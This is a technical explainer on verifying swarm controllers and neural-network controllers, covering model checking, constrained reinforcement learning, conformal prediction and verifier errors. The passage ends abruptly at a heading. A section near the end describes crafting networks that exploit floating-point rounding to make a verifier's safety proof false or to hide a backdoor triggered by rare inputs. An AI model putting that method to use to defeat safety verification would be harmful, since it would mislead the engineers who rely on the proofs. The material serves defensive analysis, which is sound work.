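v' = w·v + c₁r₁(p − x) + c₂r₂(g − x)

x' = x + v'

Here w, c₁ and c₂ are settings, and r₁ and r₂ are fresh random numbers between 0 and 1. With badly chosen settings, the particles swing further and further out.

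In 2002, Maurice Clerc and James Kennedy published conditions that prevent this. They analyzed a simplified particle, with p and g fixed and no randomness. Write φ for the total strength of the pull, c₁r₁ + c₂r₂. The simplified particle settles if w lies between −1 and 1 and

0 < φ < 2(1 + w)

Commonly used settings based on their work are roughly w = 0.73 and c₁ = c₂ = 1.5. The pull φ is then at most 3, below the limit of 3.46.

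In the real algorithm, φ changes at random from step to step, and a sequence of pulls can be unstable even if each would be stable on its own. Riccardo Poli later included the randomness, while still keeping p and g fixed. When c₁ and c₂ are equal, the spread of a particle's positions stays bounded only if

c₁ + c₂ < 24(1 − w²) / (7 − 5w)

For w = 0.73 the right-hand side is 3.35, so the usual settings satisfy the condition. With c₁ = c₂ = 2, the average pull is 2 and the particle's average position still settles, but c₁ + c₂ is 4, which exceeds 3.35, so the particle's swings around that average grow without limit.

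These conditions bound the particles' motion but not the quality of the answer. If every particle comes to rest at the same point, then p, g and x are equal and the velocity is zero, so no particle moves again. This can happen at a point where a slightly different candidate would score better. An engineer who tunes a controller this way therefore has to verify the result separately, as with a controller from a genetic algorithm.

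### Checking every joint state

Hand derivations rarely work for robots that switch between modes. *On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Winfield, Sa and colleagues, 2005) proposed writing both the robots' rules and the desired group behaviour in temporal logic. Its example was the alpha algorithm, which keeps a swarm together using only short-range radio. A robot normally drives forward, but turns around if it has fewer than α neighbours in range. Once it has enough neighbours again, it turns in a random direction so that the swarm doesn't collapse to a point.

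They simplified the world to a grid on which robots have four possible headings, set α to 1, and left out collision avoidance. One of their two group properties requires that moments when every robot has a neighbour keep recurring. The other requires that, from some time on, every robot always has at least k neighbours. Winfield and colleagues point out that a swarm could satisfy even the second property after splitting into separate groups.

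Writing such specifications correctly takes care. One formula was meant to let only one robot move at a time, and joined the statements "robot 1 moves", "robot 2 moves" and so on with "exclusive or". Under the usual definition, a chain of exclusive ors is true whenever an odd number of the statements are true, so the formula also allows three robots to move together.

Winfield and colleagues made only first attempts at proofs, using a theorem prover and a finite version of the problem. Dixon, Winfield and colleagues then applied the model checker NuSMV to the alpha algorithm in *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2012). The number of joint states the checker has to explore grows exponentially with the number of robots. On a 5-by-5 grid, one robot has 200 states (25 positions × 4 headings × 2 modes). Two robots have up to 40,000 joint states, three up to 8 million and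 ten up to about 10²³.

The property was that every robot is connected again and again, forever. Dixon and colleagues tried two robots on grids from 5 by 5 to 8 by 8, and three robots on the two smallest grids. The opposite edges of each grid are joined, so a robot can drive north indefinitely. The verdict depended on how the model ordered the robots' moves:

| How the robots move | Two robots | Three robots |
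|---|---|---|
| One at a time, in any order that never leaves a robot out for good | Fails | Fails |
| Each once per round, in any order | Fails | Fails |
| Each once per round, in a fixed order | Fails | Fails |
| All at the same time | Holds | Fails |

In the first kind of model, one robot can take hundreds of steps while another waits, which real robots don't do. Dixon and colleagues consider simultaneous movement the best match for the physical swarm. When the robots moved simultaneously, the two-robot checks took less than a second. The three-robot checks took less than an hour on the 5 by 5 grid and more than an hour on the 6 by 6 grid.

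In the counterexample for three robots, two drive north side by side, or one behind the other, and always have each other as a neighbour. The third starts out heading south, loses contact after one step, turns around and follows them. By then it is two squares behind, and its radio reaches only one square. All three move at the same speed, so it never catches up.

Increasing the radio range to two squares didn't help, and neither did requiring two neighbours instead of one. Simulation showed the same behaviour. In *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms*, Dixon matches the failures to a known flaw in the algorithm, which appears when a single link connects part of the swarm to the rest. Some of the failures don't depend on the edges of the grid, so they also occur on a larger or infinite one. Success on a small grid or with few robots doesn't guarantee success on a larger grid or with more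 robots, as the step from two robots to three shows.

### Counting robots instead of tracking them

If the robots are identical, the model can record how many are in each mode without recording which ones. Konur, Dixon and Fisher, in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, used this "counting abstraction" for robots that collect food. Each robot is searching, grabbing, depositing food, returning home without food, or resting. A hundred robots can be distributed over these five modes in 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, ways if we distinguish between them, but in only 4.6 million ways if we count them. (The actual model is larger because it also contains timers and the swarm's energy.)

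Konur and colleagues analyzed swarms of 100 to 500 robots with PRISM, a model checker that can calculate the probability that a property holds. Each robot uses 50 units of energy per second while searching, and each item of food adds 250 units to the swarm's total, which starts at 2 million.

In the first scenario, the chance of finding food stays constant. PRISM gave a probability of 0.59 that the swarm's energy is never below its starting level between 2,000 and 10,000 seconds. In the second scenario, food becomes scarcer. The energy then stays above 1.9 million with probability 1, but if it ever exceeds 3 million, the probability that it is still above that level at the end is 0.31.

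The model behind these probabilities calculates how many robots should change mode at each step and rounds the result, rather than simulating each robot's luck. If 100 are searching and the chance of finding food is 0.3, exactly 30 find some. The first calculation covered 100 to 500 robots and food-finding chances from 0 to 1. The 0.59 therefore seems to be the share of these settings in which the swarm keeps its energy, not the chance that a particular swarm does. Similarly, a probability of 1 doesn't rule out an unlucky run in which hardly any robot finds food. The rounding can also mislead when numbers are small. If four robots are searching and each has a 0.1 chance of finding food, the expected number of finds is 0.4, which rounds to zero at every step.

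The model also leaves out the robots' positions and the time they spend avoiding each other. A longer article, *Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking* (2012), continues this work with PRISM. More recently, *A Multi-Level Corroborative Approach* (2024) combines several verification techniques with trials on DOTS, a physical swarm platform.

### Proofs for any number of robots

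A swarm may gain or lose robots during a mission, so an engineer would like a proof that covers every size. Checking sizes one by one never finishes. In *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* (1986), Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen showed that no program can decide, for every possible rule the robots might follow, whether swarms of all sizes behave as required. Apt looks back on the paper in *Two three pages papers* (2012).

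Checking a property for swarms of every size is undecidable in general, because the robots can act as a computer's memory. In a row of N identical robots, each robot can store one cell, and rules can make neighbouring robots carry out a program step by step. The row can run any program that needs at most N cells. If a robot turns on a red light when the program finishes, the statement "no row of any length ever shows a red light" is true exactly when the program runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide this for every program. The problem is undecidable only because the number of robots is unlimited, since for any fixed N the row has finitely many states and a model checker can settle that case.

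The general problem is undecidable, but methods can still work on restricted kinds of swarm. Emerson and Namjoshi proved in *Automatic Verification of Parameterized Synchronous Systems* that the problem is decidable for one control process combined with any number of identical user processes, all moving in step.

Another approach is to find a cutoff, a group size at which checking the property settles it for all larger groups. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) gives a technique for finding one, so that a model checker has to examine only a single system of that size. *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2016) identifies three classes of system for which there are cutoff procedures.

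*A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (2015) shows how such a method works for a property that concerns one robot at a time. Because the robots are identical, checking the property for robot 1 is enough. The model keeps robot 1 in full and replaces the others with a single "abstract" robot, whose state is the set of modes that at least one of the replaced robots occupies. For the five foraging modes there are 31 such sets, whether the swarm has ten robots or a million.

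When a searching robot goes to rest, the set {searching, resting} becomes {resting} if that robot was the last one searching, and otherwise stays the same. The abstract model doesn't store the number of robots, so it allows both outcomes. Every run of a real swarm therefore matches a run of the abstract model, and a property that holds in the abstract model holds for swarms of every size.

The abstract model also contains runs that no real swarm could produce. In one, searching robots keep going to rest and none of them returns, yet there are always searchers left. Because of such runs, a violation in the abstract model may be a false alarm. Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore look for a size c at which a real swarm can reproduce the moves of the abstract model. If they find one, c is a cutoff, and checking a swarm of c robots is enough.

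Kouvaros implemented these procedures in a model checker called MCMAS-P and tested it on swarm foraging and aggregation algorithms and on protocols for ordinary computers. The examples use small finite models. The encoding of the alpha algorithm, for instance, places the robots on a finite grid, so a proof that covers any number of robots doesn't cover every size of space.

Other work changes the question:

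- *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* looks for behaviour that appears only in large groups. If a swarm has the behaviour, the method finds a bound above which every swarm shows it.
- Kouvaros, Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *Symbolic Synthesis of Fault-Tolerance Ratios in Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, calculate the largest proportion of faulty agents with which a property still holds, again for groups of unlimited size.
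- Lomuscio and Pirovano, in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, extend the approach to robots that act at random. The general problem is undecidable here too, and their procedure doesn't always reach an answer.

### Groups of neural controllers

Neural networks make a group of agents even harder to verify. VenMAS, a tool that Michael Akintunde, Elena Botoeva, Kouvaros and Lomuscio presented in 2020, translates the agents, their networks and their environment into a mixed-integer program. One of its test cases is VerticalCAS, the system that advises pilots to climb or descend. The mixed-integer program needs a copy of each agent's network for every time step. Two aircraft, each with a 100-neuron network, require 2,000 ReLUs over ten steps, and each ReLU may double the number of cases. VenMAS checks only a fixed number of steps because,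 even with one neural agent, whether the system can ever reach a given state is undecidable in general.

Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell (2024), in *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, combine this line of work with the methods for groups of any size. Their agents are copies of one template, in which a neural network interprets what the agent observes and ordinary program code chooses the action. They prove that verifying an abstract system with a bounded number of agents is enough to verify groups of any size. The verifier still has to analyze the networks in the abstract system. The agents must also remain copies of the template, so the result wouldn't cover a group in which each agent continues to learn from its own experience.

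For now, engineers mostly evaluate larger groups of learned controllers by running them. Gadipudi and colleagues, for example, simulated twenty drones with controllers trained in groups of three. The methods for finite-state swarms don't apply directly to these drones because their positions and velocities vary continuously. Without a cutoff theorem for such systems, a proof for three drones would not cover larger groups.

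## Bounds that hold on average or with a stated probability

When a controller is too large to verify, or no model of the plant is accurate enough for a proof, an engineer can still run the system many times and measure what it does. The measurements can support a claim about the average run, or about all runs except a small fraction ε. Both claims are weaker than a proof that the limit holds in every run, although people call all three "safety guarantees".

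### Limits on average cost

In constrained reinforcement learning, the learner receives a cost as well as a reward, for example one unit of cost for every step spent in a forbidden area. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes limits on the expected cost of a run, limits on the probability that the cost exceeds a threshold, and limits that apply at every step. Most algorithms look for the controller with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a set limit.

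In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give an example with a cost budget of 25. A controller that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 runs and a cost of 100 in the other ten has an average cost of 10. That average is well within the budget, but each of the ten runs incurs four times the budget.

A limit on average cost slightly restricts how often bad runs can happen. Costs are never negative, so the average would exceed a budget of 25 if more than one run in four cost 100 or more, or if more than one in 40 cost 1,000 or more.

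*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares the two kinds of limit on a small problem. Each move to the left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, and moving right stops this. If damage may never exceed 5, the best controller moves left five times and then right. If only the expected damage is limited to 5, the best controller moves left with probability 5/6 each time. Both earn 5 on average, but with the second controller a third of runs do more than 5 units of damage and about 2% do more than 20.

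Many algorithms enforce the budget by maximizing

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − budget)

where the weight λ rises while the average cost is too high. Two controllers with the same average cost get the same penalty, however bad their worst runs are. When the controller is a neural network, this procedure doesn't guarantee even the average.

Tetteh and Fleming trained controllers with five standard algorithms and then ran each finished controller 100 times. In one task, a simulated robot must reach a series of goals without touching hazards. The budget is again 25:

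| Algorithm | Average reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst tenth of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only constrained policy optimization (CPO) met the limit on average, but its robot barely performed the task. On two harder tasks, the worst tenth of runs reached 10 to 18 times the limit.

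They then tried four kinds of stricter constraint, some of which penalize the worst runs directly. On the hazard task, the reward fell towards zero before the worst tenth of runs came within budget. On simulated running robots with a speed limit, several methods succeeded without losing much reward, including an ordinary Lagrangian method trained with a lower budget. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that success depends on how often a controller can produce runs that are both safe and high in reward. Their stricter criterion still allows rare disasters, because one run in 100 can have a cost of 250 if the others have a cost of zero.

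### Trying new settings on a real machine

Constrained reinforcement learning can break its limits many times during training, which matters if the training happens on a real machine. SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, is designed to avoid any unsafe trial. It suits problems with a few adjustable parameters, such as controller gains, and needs at least one combination of values known to be safe.

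SafeOpt models the results with a Gaussian process. For every untested setting a, this statistical model gives a prediction μ(a) and an uncertainty σ(a), which is larger further from the settings already tested. SafeOpt then repeats three steps, which *PACSBO* (2024) summarizes:

1. Compute a cautious estimate of the safety margin, μ(a) − s·σ(a), and treat a setting as safe only if this estimate is above the limit.
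2. Among the safe settings, find those that might perform best and those that might enlarge the safe set.
3. Try the most uncertain of these and add the result to the model.

The factor s must be large enough for the estimate to lie below the true margin. Choosing it requires an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, which measures how rough the function is. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) restates a theorem that, if this bound is correct, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe setting when measurements are exact and avoids unsafe settings with high probability when they are noisy. The stated probability doesn't account for the chance that the bound on the norm is wrong.

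A bound on slope works in a similar way. Suppose a gain of 1 gives a safety margin of 2, and the margin is assumed to change by at most 4 per unit of gain. A gain of 1.4 then leaves a margin of at least 0.4, so it is considered safe to try. If the margin actually falls by 8 per unit, a gain of 1.4 gives a margin of −1.2, which is unsafe. Assuming a slope of 100 would rule out this unsafe trial, but the next gain could then differ from the first by at most 0.02. If the gain can only be set in steps of 0.05, the search cannot try any gain other than the first.

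*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) reports both problems for the RKHS norm. A bound that is too low easily leads to unsafe trials, and one that is too high can stop the search. Engineers currently cannot derive a correct bound from what they usually know about a plant. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that, for this reason, nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type methods are safe in practice. It recommends LosBO, which relies instead on a slope bound. Engineers can judge such a bound more easily, though they can still get it wrong.

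Others estimate the norm from the trials. *PACSBO* does this separately for different regions, so that the search can move faster where the function is smooth. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that its algorithm is safe with a stated probability. Any such estimate still requires assumptions, because a function can look smooth at every tested setting and have a narrow spike between two of them, just as a network can between two test inputs.

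### What a series of successful runs proves

Testing a finished controller requires no assumption about smoothness. Suppose the controller fails in a fraction ε of runs or more. The chance that N independent runs all succeed is then at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. If the engineer chooses N so that this chance is no more than β, a controller that bad passes the test with probability at most β. Taking logarithms, and remembering that ln(1 − ε) is negative, gives

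N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, this is 13.816/0.01005 = 1,374.6, so the test needs 1,375 runs. If none fails, the engineer can state with confidence 1 − β, or 99.9999%, that the failure rate is below 1%. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the network or the complexity of the plant. It grows only logarithmically in 1/β, but each tenfold reduction in ε takes about ten times as many runs.

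The engineer must fix N in advance. Someone who restarts the count after every failure, without changing the controller, will eventually see 1,375 successes in a row even if the failure rate is above 1%.

After two flights without a collision, the engineer can rule out only failure rates above 78%, at 95% confidence. Even 10,000 successful runs rule out only rates above 0.03% at the same confidence, which helps explain why Lin and colleagues' random tests missed many unsafe starting states.

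Aircraft engineers commonly aim for a catastrophic failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour. Establishing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft flying day and night would need 34 years, and any change to the controller would restart the count.

Simulation is faster. If 10,000 processors each run 1,000 times faster than real time, they simulate 3 billion hours in 300 hours. But the result bounds the failure rate only in the simulator. To apply this bound to the aircraft, the engineer would have to know that conditions missing from the simulator cause less than one failure in a billion hours, and no number of simulated runs can establish that.

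### Choosing a design from samples

The formula for N assumes the controller was finished before the test. If the engineer uses the same runs to choose the design, the design fits those runs better than new ones. The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed in the 2000s, corrects for this.

Suppose an engineer records N commands from a controller and wants the narrowest band that contains them all. The band runs from the smallest to the largest recorded command, so the engineer has chosen two numbers to fit the data. In general, for a design with d adjustable numbers, the probability that the chosen design fails in more than a fraction ε of new cases is at most

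(1 − ε)ᴺ + Nε(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻¹ + … (d terms in all)

The terms are the probabilities of 0, 1, …, d − 1 failures in N cases. With d = 1, the sum is the same as for a finished controller. For ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁶, the two-number band needs 1,661 samples, and a design with ten numbers needs about 3,260.

This result requires the design problem to be convex, which means, roughly, that a mixture of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. Training a neural network isn't a convex problem, so engineers usually test the trained network on new runs instead.

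### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses a set of measured errors to bound the next one. Suppose a network estimates a car's position, and an engineer compares 99 of its estimates with the true positions and finds that the 95th smallest error is 0.4 metres. If the next case comes from the same source, its error is at most 0.4 metres with probability at least 0.95.

This holds because all 100 errors, including the new one, are equally likely to appear in any order. The new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and in 95 of those cases it is no larger than the 95th smallest of the others. In general, with m measured errors, or "scores", the engineer takes the one with rank (m + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The argument doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed or how the network works.

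The 0.95 is an average over all the sets of 99 errors that the engineer might have collected. The bound from any one set has a 44% chance of covering less than 95% of new cases. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, therefore state two numbers. Coverage is the fraction of new cases inside the bound, and confidence is the probability that the calibration data give a bound with at least that coverage. Using the largest of the 99 errors as the bound raises the confidence in 95% coverage from 56% to 99.4%. The higher figure is 1 − 0.95⁹⁹ = 0.994, the same calculation as for a test without failures.

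#### Reachable sets that may leave something out

To bound a network's outputs in this way, the engineer runs it on random inputs from the set X. The simplest method measures how far each output lies from its average, relative to its usual spread, and scores the run by the largest of these distances. One threshold on this score then gives a range for every output. Together the ranges form a box, which may be much too large.

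Hashemi and colleagues shrink the box. They take a separate sample of outputs, compress it to fewer dimensions, and form the smallest convex shape around it. They then use conformal prediction to bound how far new outputs lie outside this shape, and enlarge the shape by that bound.

They tested the methods on networks that label every pixel of an image, for inputs in which many pixels, or all of them, can change:

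| Network and images | Parameters | Image size | Coverage | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet1, lung X-rays | 14.8 million | 512 × 512 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| UNet2, eye scans | 5.5 million | 304 × 304 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| BiSeNet, street scenes | 12.5 million | 720 × 960 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| HRNetV2, street scenes (box only) | 65.9 million | 1,024 × 2,048 | 99% | 3.5 min |

The stated confidence is 99.7% in each row. α,β-CROWN and NNV ran out of memory on the first three networks.

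Because running these networks is slow, Hashemi and colleagues measured the actual coverage for only one image, with BiSeNet. In a million new samples, they report a miss rate of 3.08 in a million, far below the permitted 1,000. A million samples can't produce 3.08 misses, so the figure may count single outputs instead of whole images, which would understate how often whole images miss. A clearer measurement, on a smaller network with 60 hidden layers, found 12 misses in a million, where the method allowed 100.

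NNV used conformal prediction, a statistical method, for larger networks at VNN-COMP 2025. Kaulen and colleagues note that it gives only probabilistic guarantees, but a correct verdict earned as many points as a full proof. In *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), the tool's developers apply the method to TinyYOLO, a network that detects objects in images. They checked three of the benchmark's 72 properties, using 9,230 calibration samples for each. All three passed with coverage and confidence of 99.9%, and each took about two minutes. Tumlin and colleagues point out that the computed set is not an over-approximation and may omit the outputs of some inputs. A property can therefore pass even though a counterexample exists.

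#### Closed loops

For a car or aircraft that steers by camera, an engineer can combine statistics with a proof. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses conformal prediction to bound the error of the network that interprets the images, then passes that bound to a reachability tool, which analyzes the controller and a known model of the plant. The bound varies with the state, so poor camera performance in one region doesn't loosen the analysis everywhere else. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) takes the same approach.

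The engineer has to account for every step of the run. If the error bound holds with probability 0.999 at each of 50 steps, the chance of at least one miss is at most 50 × 0.001 = 0.05, so the bound holds for the whole run with probability at least 0.95. Over 1,000 steps, the same calculation gives a limit of 1, which is no guarantee. Scoring each calibration run by its largest error bounds the whole run at once, but needs a full run for each score. The engineer can't use 1,000 frames from a single drive as 1,000 scores, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and the argument about ranks no longer applies.

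### When new cases differ from the sample

All these statistical bounds assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the sample. Suppose an error bound covers 95% of cases on dry roads, where the engineer collected the data, but only 60% on ice. If 30% of winter driving is on ice and the rest is on dry roads, coverage falls to 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 60% = 84.5%. The engineer cannot detect this drop from the calibration data, which includes no driving on ice. Retraining the controller can also change the distribution, because the new controller drives the car into different situations.

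The assumption fails against an attacker, who looks for the worst input. Suppose a network adds up 10,000 inputs, each between −1 and 1. Its largest possible output is 10,000. With random inputs, positive and negative values mostly cancel, so the largest output in 8,000 samples is only about 220. A conformal bound near 220 is correct for random inputs, but an attacker who sets every input to 1 gets an output about 45 times larger.

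Hashemi and colleagues compare conformal prediction with randomized smoothing, which replaces a network's answer with the majority vote of its answers on many noisy copies of the input. On HRNetV2, two smoothing methods left 5 to 39% of pixels undecided, depending on the settings, while conformal prediction left less than 0.08%. However, the smoothing guarantee applies to every change within a given radius, though only for the smoothed network, whereas the conformal guarantee applies to changes drawn uniformly at random. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge this difference and leave the worst case to future work.

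#### Allowing for a limited change

Robust conformal prediction, which Maxime Cauchois and colleagues developed, is a suggested way to extend the method to cases from a changed source. The engineer assumes a limit on how much the source can change. If no event becomes more than 3 percentage points more or less likely, a bound that covers 98% of the old cases still covers at least 95% of the new ones. With 99 scores, the engineer gets this bound by taking the 98th smallest score instead of the 95th.

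If the probabilities can change by 5 points, the required rank is 100, so 99 scores give no finite bound. More data would not help, because the bound would have to cover every old case. Stricter guarantees tolerate less change, so 99.9% coverage can't be guaranteed once the shift can exceed 0.1 points. The engineer also has to justify the assumed limit on the shift, and can't do so with data from the old conditions.

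An engineer who knows how the mix of conditions will change can correct the bound by giving more weight to the scores from conditions that will become more common. This doesn't help with conditions missing from the sample, such as icy roads, because there are no scores from them to weight.

#### Monitoring for drift

An engineer can also count misses during operation. If a bound should miss 5% of cases, 12 or more misses in 100 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time, so they are good evidence that conditions have changed. This method is slow for rare failures. If the failure rate rises from one in 100,000 runs to one in 10,000, the first failure still takes 10,000 runs on average. Counting misses also requires the true answer, such as the car's real position, and it detects a change only after some misses have occurred. Those misses are acceptable if they are unusually large estimation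 errors that a backup system can handle, but not if they are crashes.

Online conformal prediction adjusts the bound after each result. With a target miss rate of 5%, a simple version might widen the bound by 0.095 metres after each miss and narrow it by 0.005 metres after each success. If the errors stay within a finite range, so does the bound, so the widening and narrowing must balance in the long run. They balance when there is one miss for every 19 successes, so the long-run miss rate is 5% even if conditions keep changing.

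*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* replaces SafeOpt's assumption about the RKHS norm with online conformal prediction, but allows a chosen fraction of trials to be unsafe. The long-run rate doesn't limit when the misses occur, so a car could meet a 5% target over a year and still have most of its misses during the first week of snow.

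## Checking the verifier, the arithmetic and the model

A proof that a controller respects its limit can fail in practice if the verifier has a bug, the computer running the network rounds numbers differently than the proof assumes, or the plant doesn't match the model. An engineer auditing a proof should start with the verifier, because a bug there can make the verdict worthless even if the model is perfect.

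### How often verifiers are wrong

A verifier is a large program, and programmers can implement a sound method incorrectly. The verification competition VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for each wrong verdict, so its organizers keep count. Kaulen and colleagues and Ladner and colleagues report these numbers of wrong results on the regular track:

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
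|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agate | Not entered | Not entered | 955 |
| SuperSimple | Not entered | Not entered | 14 |
| ACT | Not entered | Not entered | 10 |

The tolerance determines how strictly the organizers checked counterexamples. The error counts include false proofs and violations reported without a valid counterexample, but only false proofs undermine a guarantee. Agate, an unfinished prototype, earned no points for counterexamples, so many of its 955 errors may be violations reported without a valid one.

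Some errors come from how the specification is read. Until 2026, the competition's specification language had no precise grammar. Each team wrote its own program to read it (a parser), and these parsers accepted slightly different inputs. The new version has a formal grammar and shared parsing software.

The organizers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a counterexample. In 2026, ACT came tenth overall but claimed proofs for all 200 instances of the vision-transformer benchmark, while α,β-CROWN claimed only 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most images for which they could find a violation, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. No tool found a counterexample, so all 200 proofs earned points. We can't tell from the scores whether ACT is much better at transformers than its rivals or some of its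 proofs are false.

### Tests with known answers

Two benchmarks avoid this problem because their designers know the answers in advance. SAT ReLU encodes 50 logic puzzles that have a solution and 50 that don't. In 2025, SobolBox gave 33 wrong answers on it, as expected of a tool that relies on sampling. In 2026, SuperSimple gave 14, although its bounding methods, CROWN and α-CROWN, are sound in theory.

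*SoundnessBench* (2024) describes 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples. Each network is trained to give a wrong answer at a few chosen points and correct answers almost everywhere else, so that the usual search methods don't find the planted points. A verifier then has to attempt a proof, and if it reports success, it has a bug. The networks exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

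The α,β-CROWN team submitted a version of this benchmark to the 2025 competition, with a counterexample in each of its 50 instances. α,β-CROWN found all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 but also reported 12 proofs, while CORA found none and reported 18 proofs. Since every instance has a counterexample, the two tools' 30 proofs must all be false. On the 2026 edition, α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers and one wrong one, which reduced its score to 440 points. Vibecheck scored 530 points with 53 correct answers.

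### When the computer rounds

Most verifiers analyze a network as if it computed with real numbers. Computers store about 7 significant digits in single precision and 16 in double precision, and round after every operation.

An output limit that holds in exact arithmetic can fail when a computer rounds. For x between 0 and 1, the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) outputs exactly 1, so the limit y ≥ 1 holds. But when x is 3/2²⁶, or about 0.00000004, x + 1 rounds to 1 in single precision, and subtracting x gives 0.99999994, which breaks the limit. In double precision, the same calculation gives exactly 1.

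In 2025, the competition's organizers replayed some counterexamples on different hardware and got different outputs. Inputs that had violated the limit on one machine no longer did so on another. The organizers therefore scored the competition twice, once requiring an exact violation and once allowing a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

Neither rule is satisfactory. With the tolerance, a checker would accept any y below 1.000001 as breaking the limit y ≥ 1, so x = 0.5 would count as a counterexample even though its output is exactly 1 and the limit holds. Without the tolerance, counterexamples were checked more strictly, which made it easier for false proofs to pass, and the organizers sometimes gave points for contradictory answers. On a set of 200 image instances, they credited NNV with 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN with 29 violations, so at least 19 instances counted as both proved and refuted. The 30 false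 proofs on SoundnessBench also earned points. With the tolerance, all of these proofs counted as wrong, and NNV fell from first place to last on the image benchmark.

In 2026, the organizers required a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted set. If the output breaks the limit only with an allowed error of 10⁻⁴, the tool that found the counterexample still earns its points, but the result doesn't count against a tool that claims a proof. The organizers run every counterexample with the same version of the same software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes verdicts reproducible but can't settle cases very close to the limit, because the reference software also rounds.

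### Networks that exploit rounding

A violation of 0.00000006 hardly matters for a car. But someone who can choose the weights can make rounding errors much larger. Suppose a network contains the calculation

s = (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴

and outputs u + 10(1 − s), where u is a safe command. In exact arithmetic s is 1, so the output is u, and a verifier can prove that it is safe. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so s is 0 and the network outputs u + 10.

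*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) shows how to construct images for which a verifier's guarantee is false. The attack also works against CROWN if the network's weights or architecture are altered. The paper concludes that a verifier which doesn't model rounding correctly or conservatively gives no guarantee against malicious inputs or networks.

Many verifiers now round their lower limits down and their upper limits up. This correctly bounds the network's exact output, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the deployed network's output can still fall outside the bounds, even at the same precision. In one of their examples, a verifier computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 in double precision and gets the range [1, 1]. A deployed program that adds the same terms in the order 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gets 0, which is outside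 that range. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next.

Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of arithmetic operations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested failed to bound these networks' outputs correctly. An attacker has to supply the network and know a good deal about the computer that will run it, so the result matters most to engineers who use someone else's network. Testing the network on that computer would probably expose a backdoor that changes most answers, but not one that also needs a rare input to trigger it.

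### Allowing for rounding

For a network trained in good faith, a safety margin can cover rounding errors. When a computer adds n numbers in single precision, in any order, the error is at most about

(n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · (sum of the numbers' absolute values)

If a neuron adds 20 numbers between −1 and 1, the error is at most about 0.00002. An engineer who needs the command to stay below 1 could then check that later layers don't amplify the error too much, and prove that the command stays below 0.99. For the malicious calculation, the absolute values add up to about 2²⁵, so the formula gives an error bound of 4, and the engineer can tell that something is wrong.

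A verifier could add such an error term to every sum in the network, but its ranges would then widen at each layer. Szász and colleagues argue that bounding the deployed network is computationally much harder than bounding the exact one. They know of no verifier that is sound when the order of operations can vary.

Another option is to run the network with whole numbers, for example by storing 0.37 as 37 hundredths. Adding whole numbers is exact in any order, as long as the sum isn't too large for the computer to store. Both papers mention this approach. But rounding the weights produces a slightly different network, so the engineer has to verify the rounded version and check that it still performs well.

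### Proofs that a second program can check

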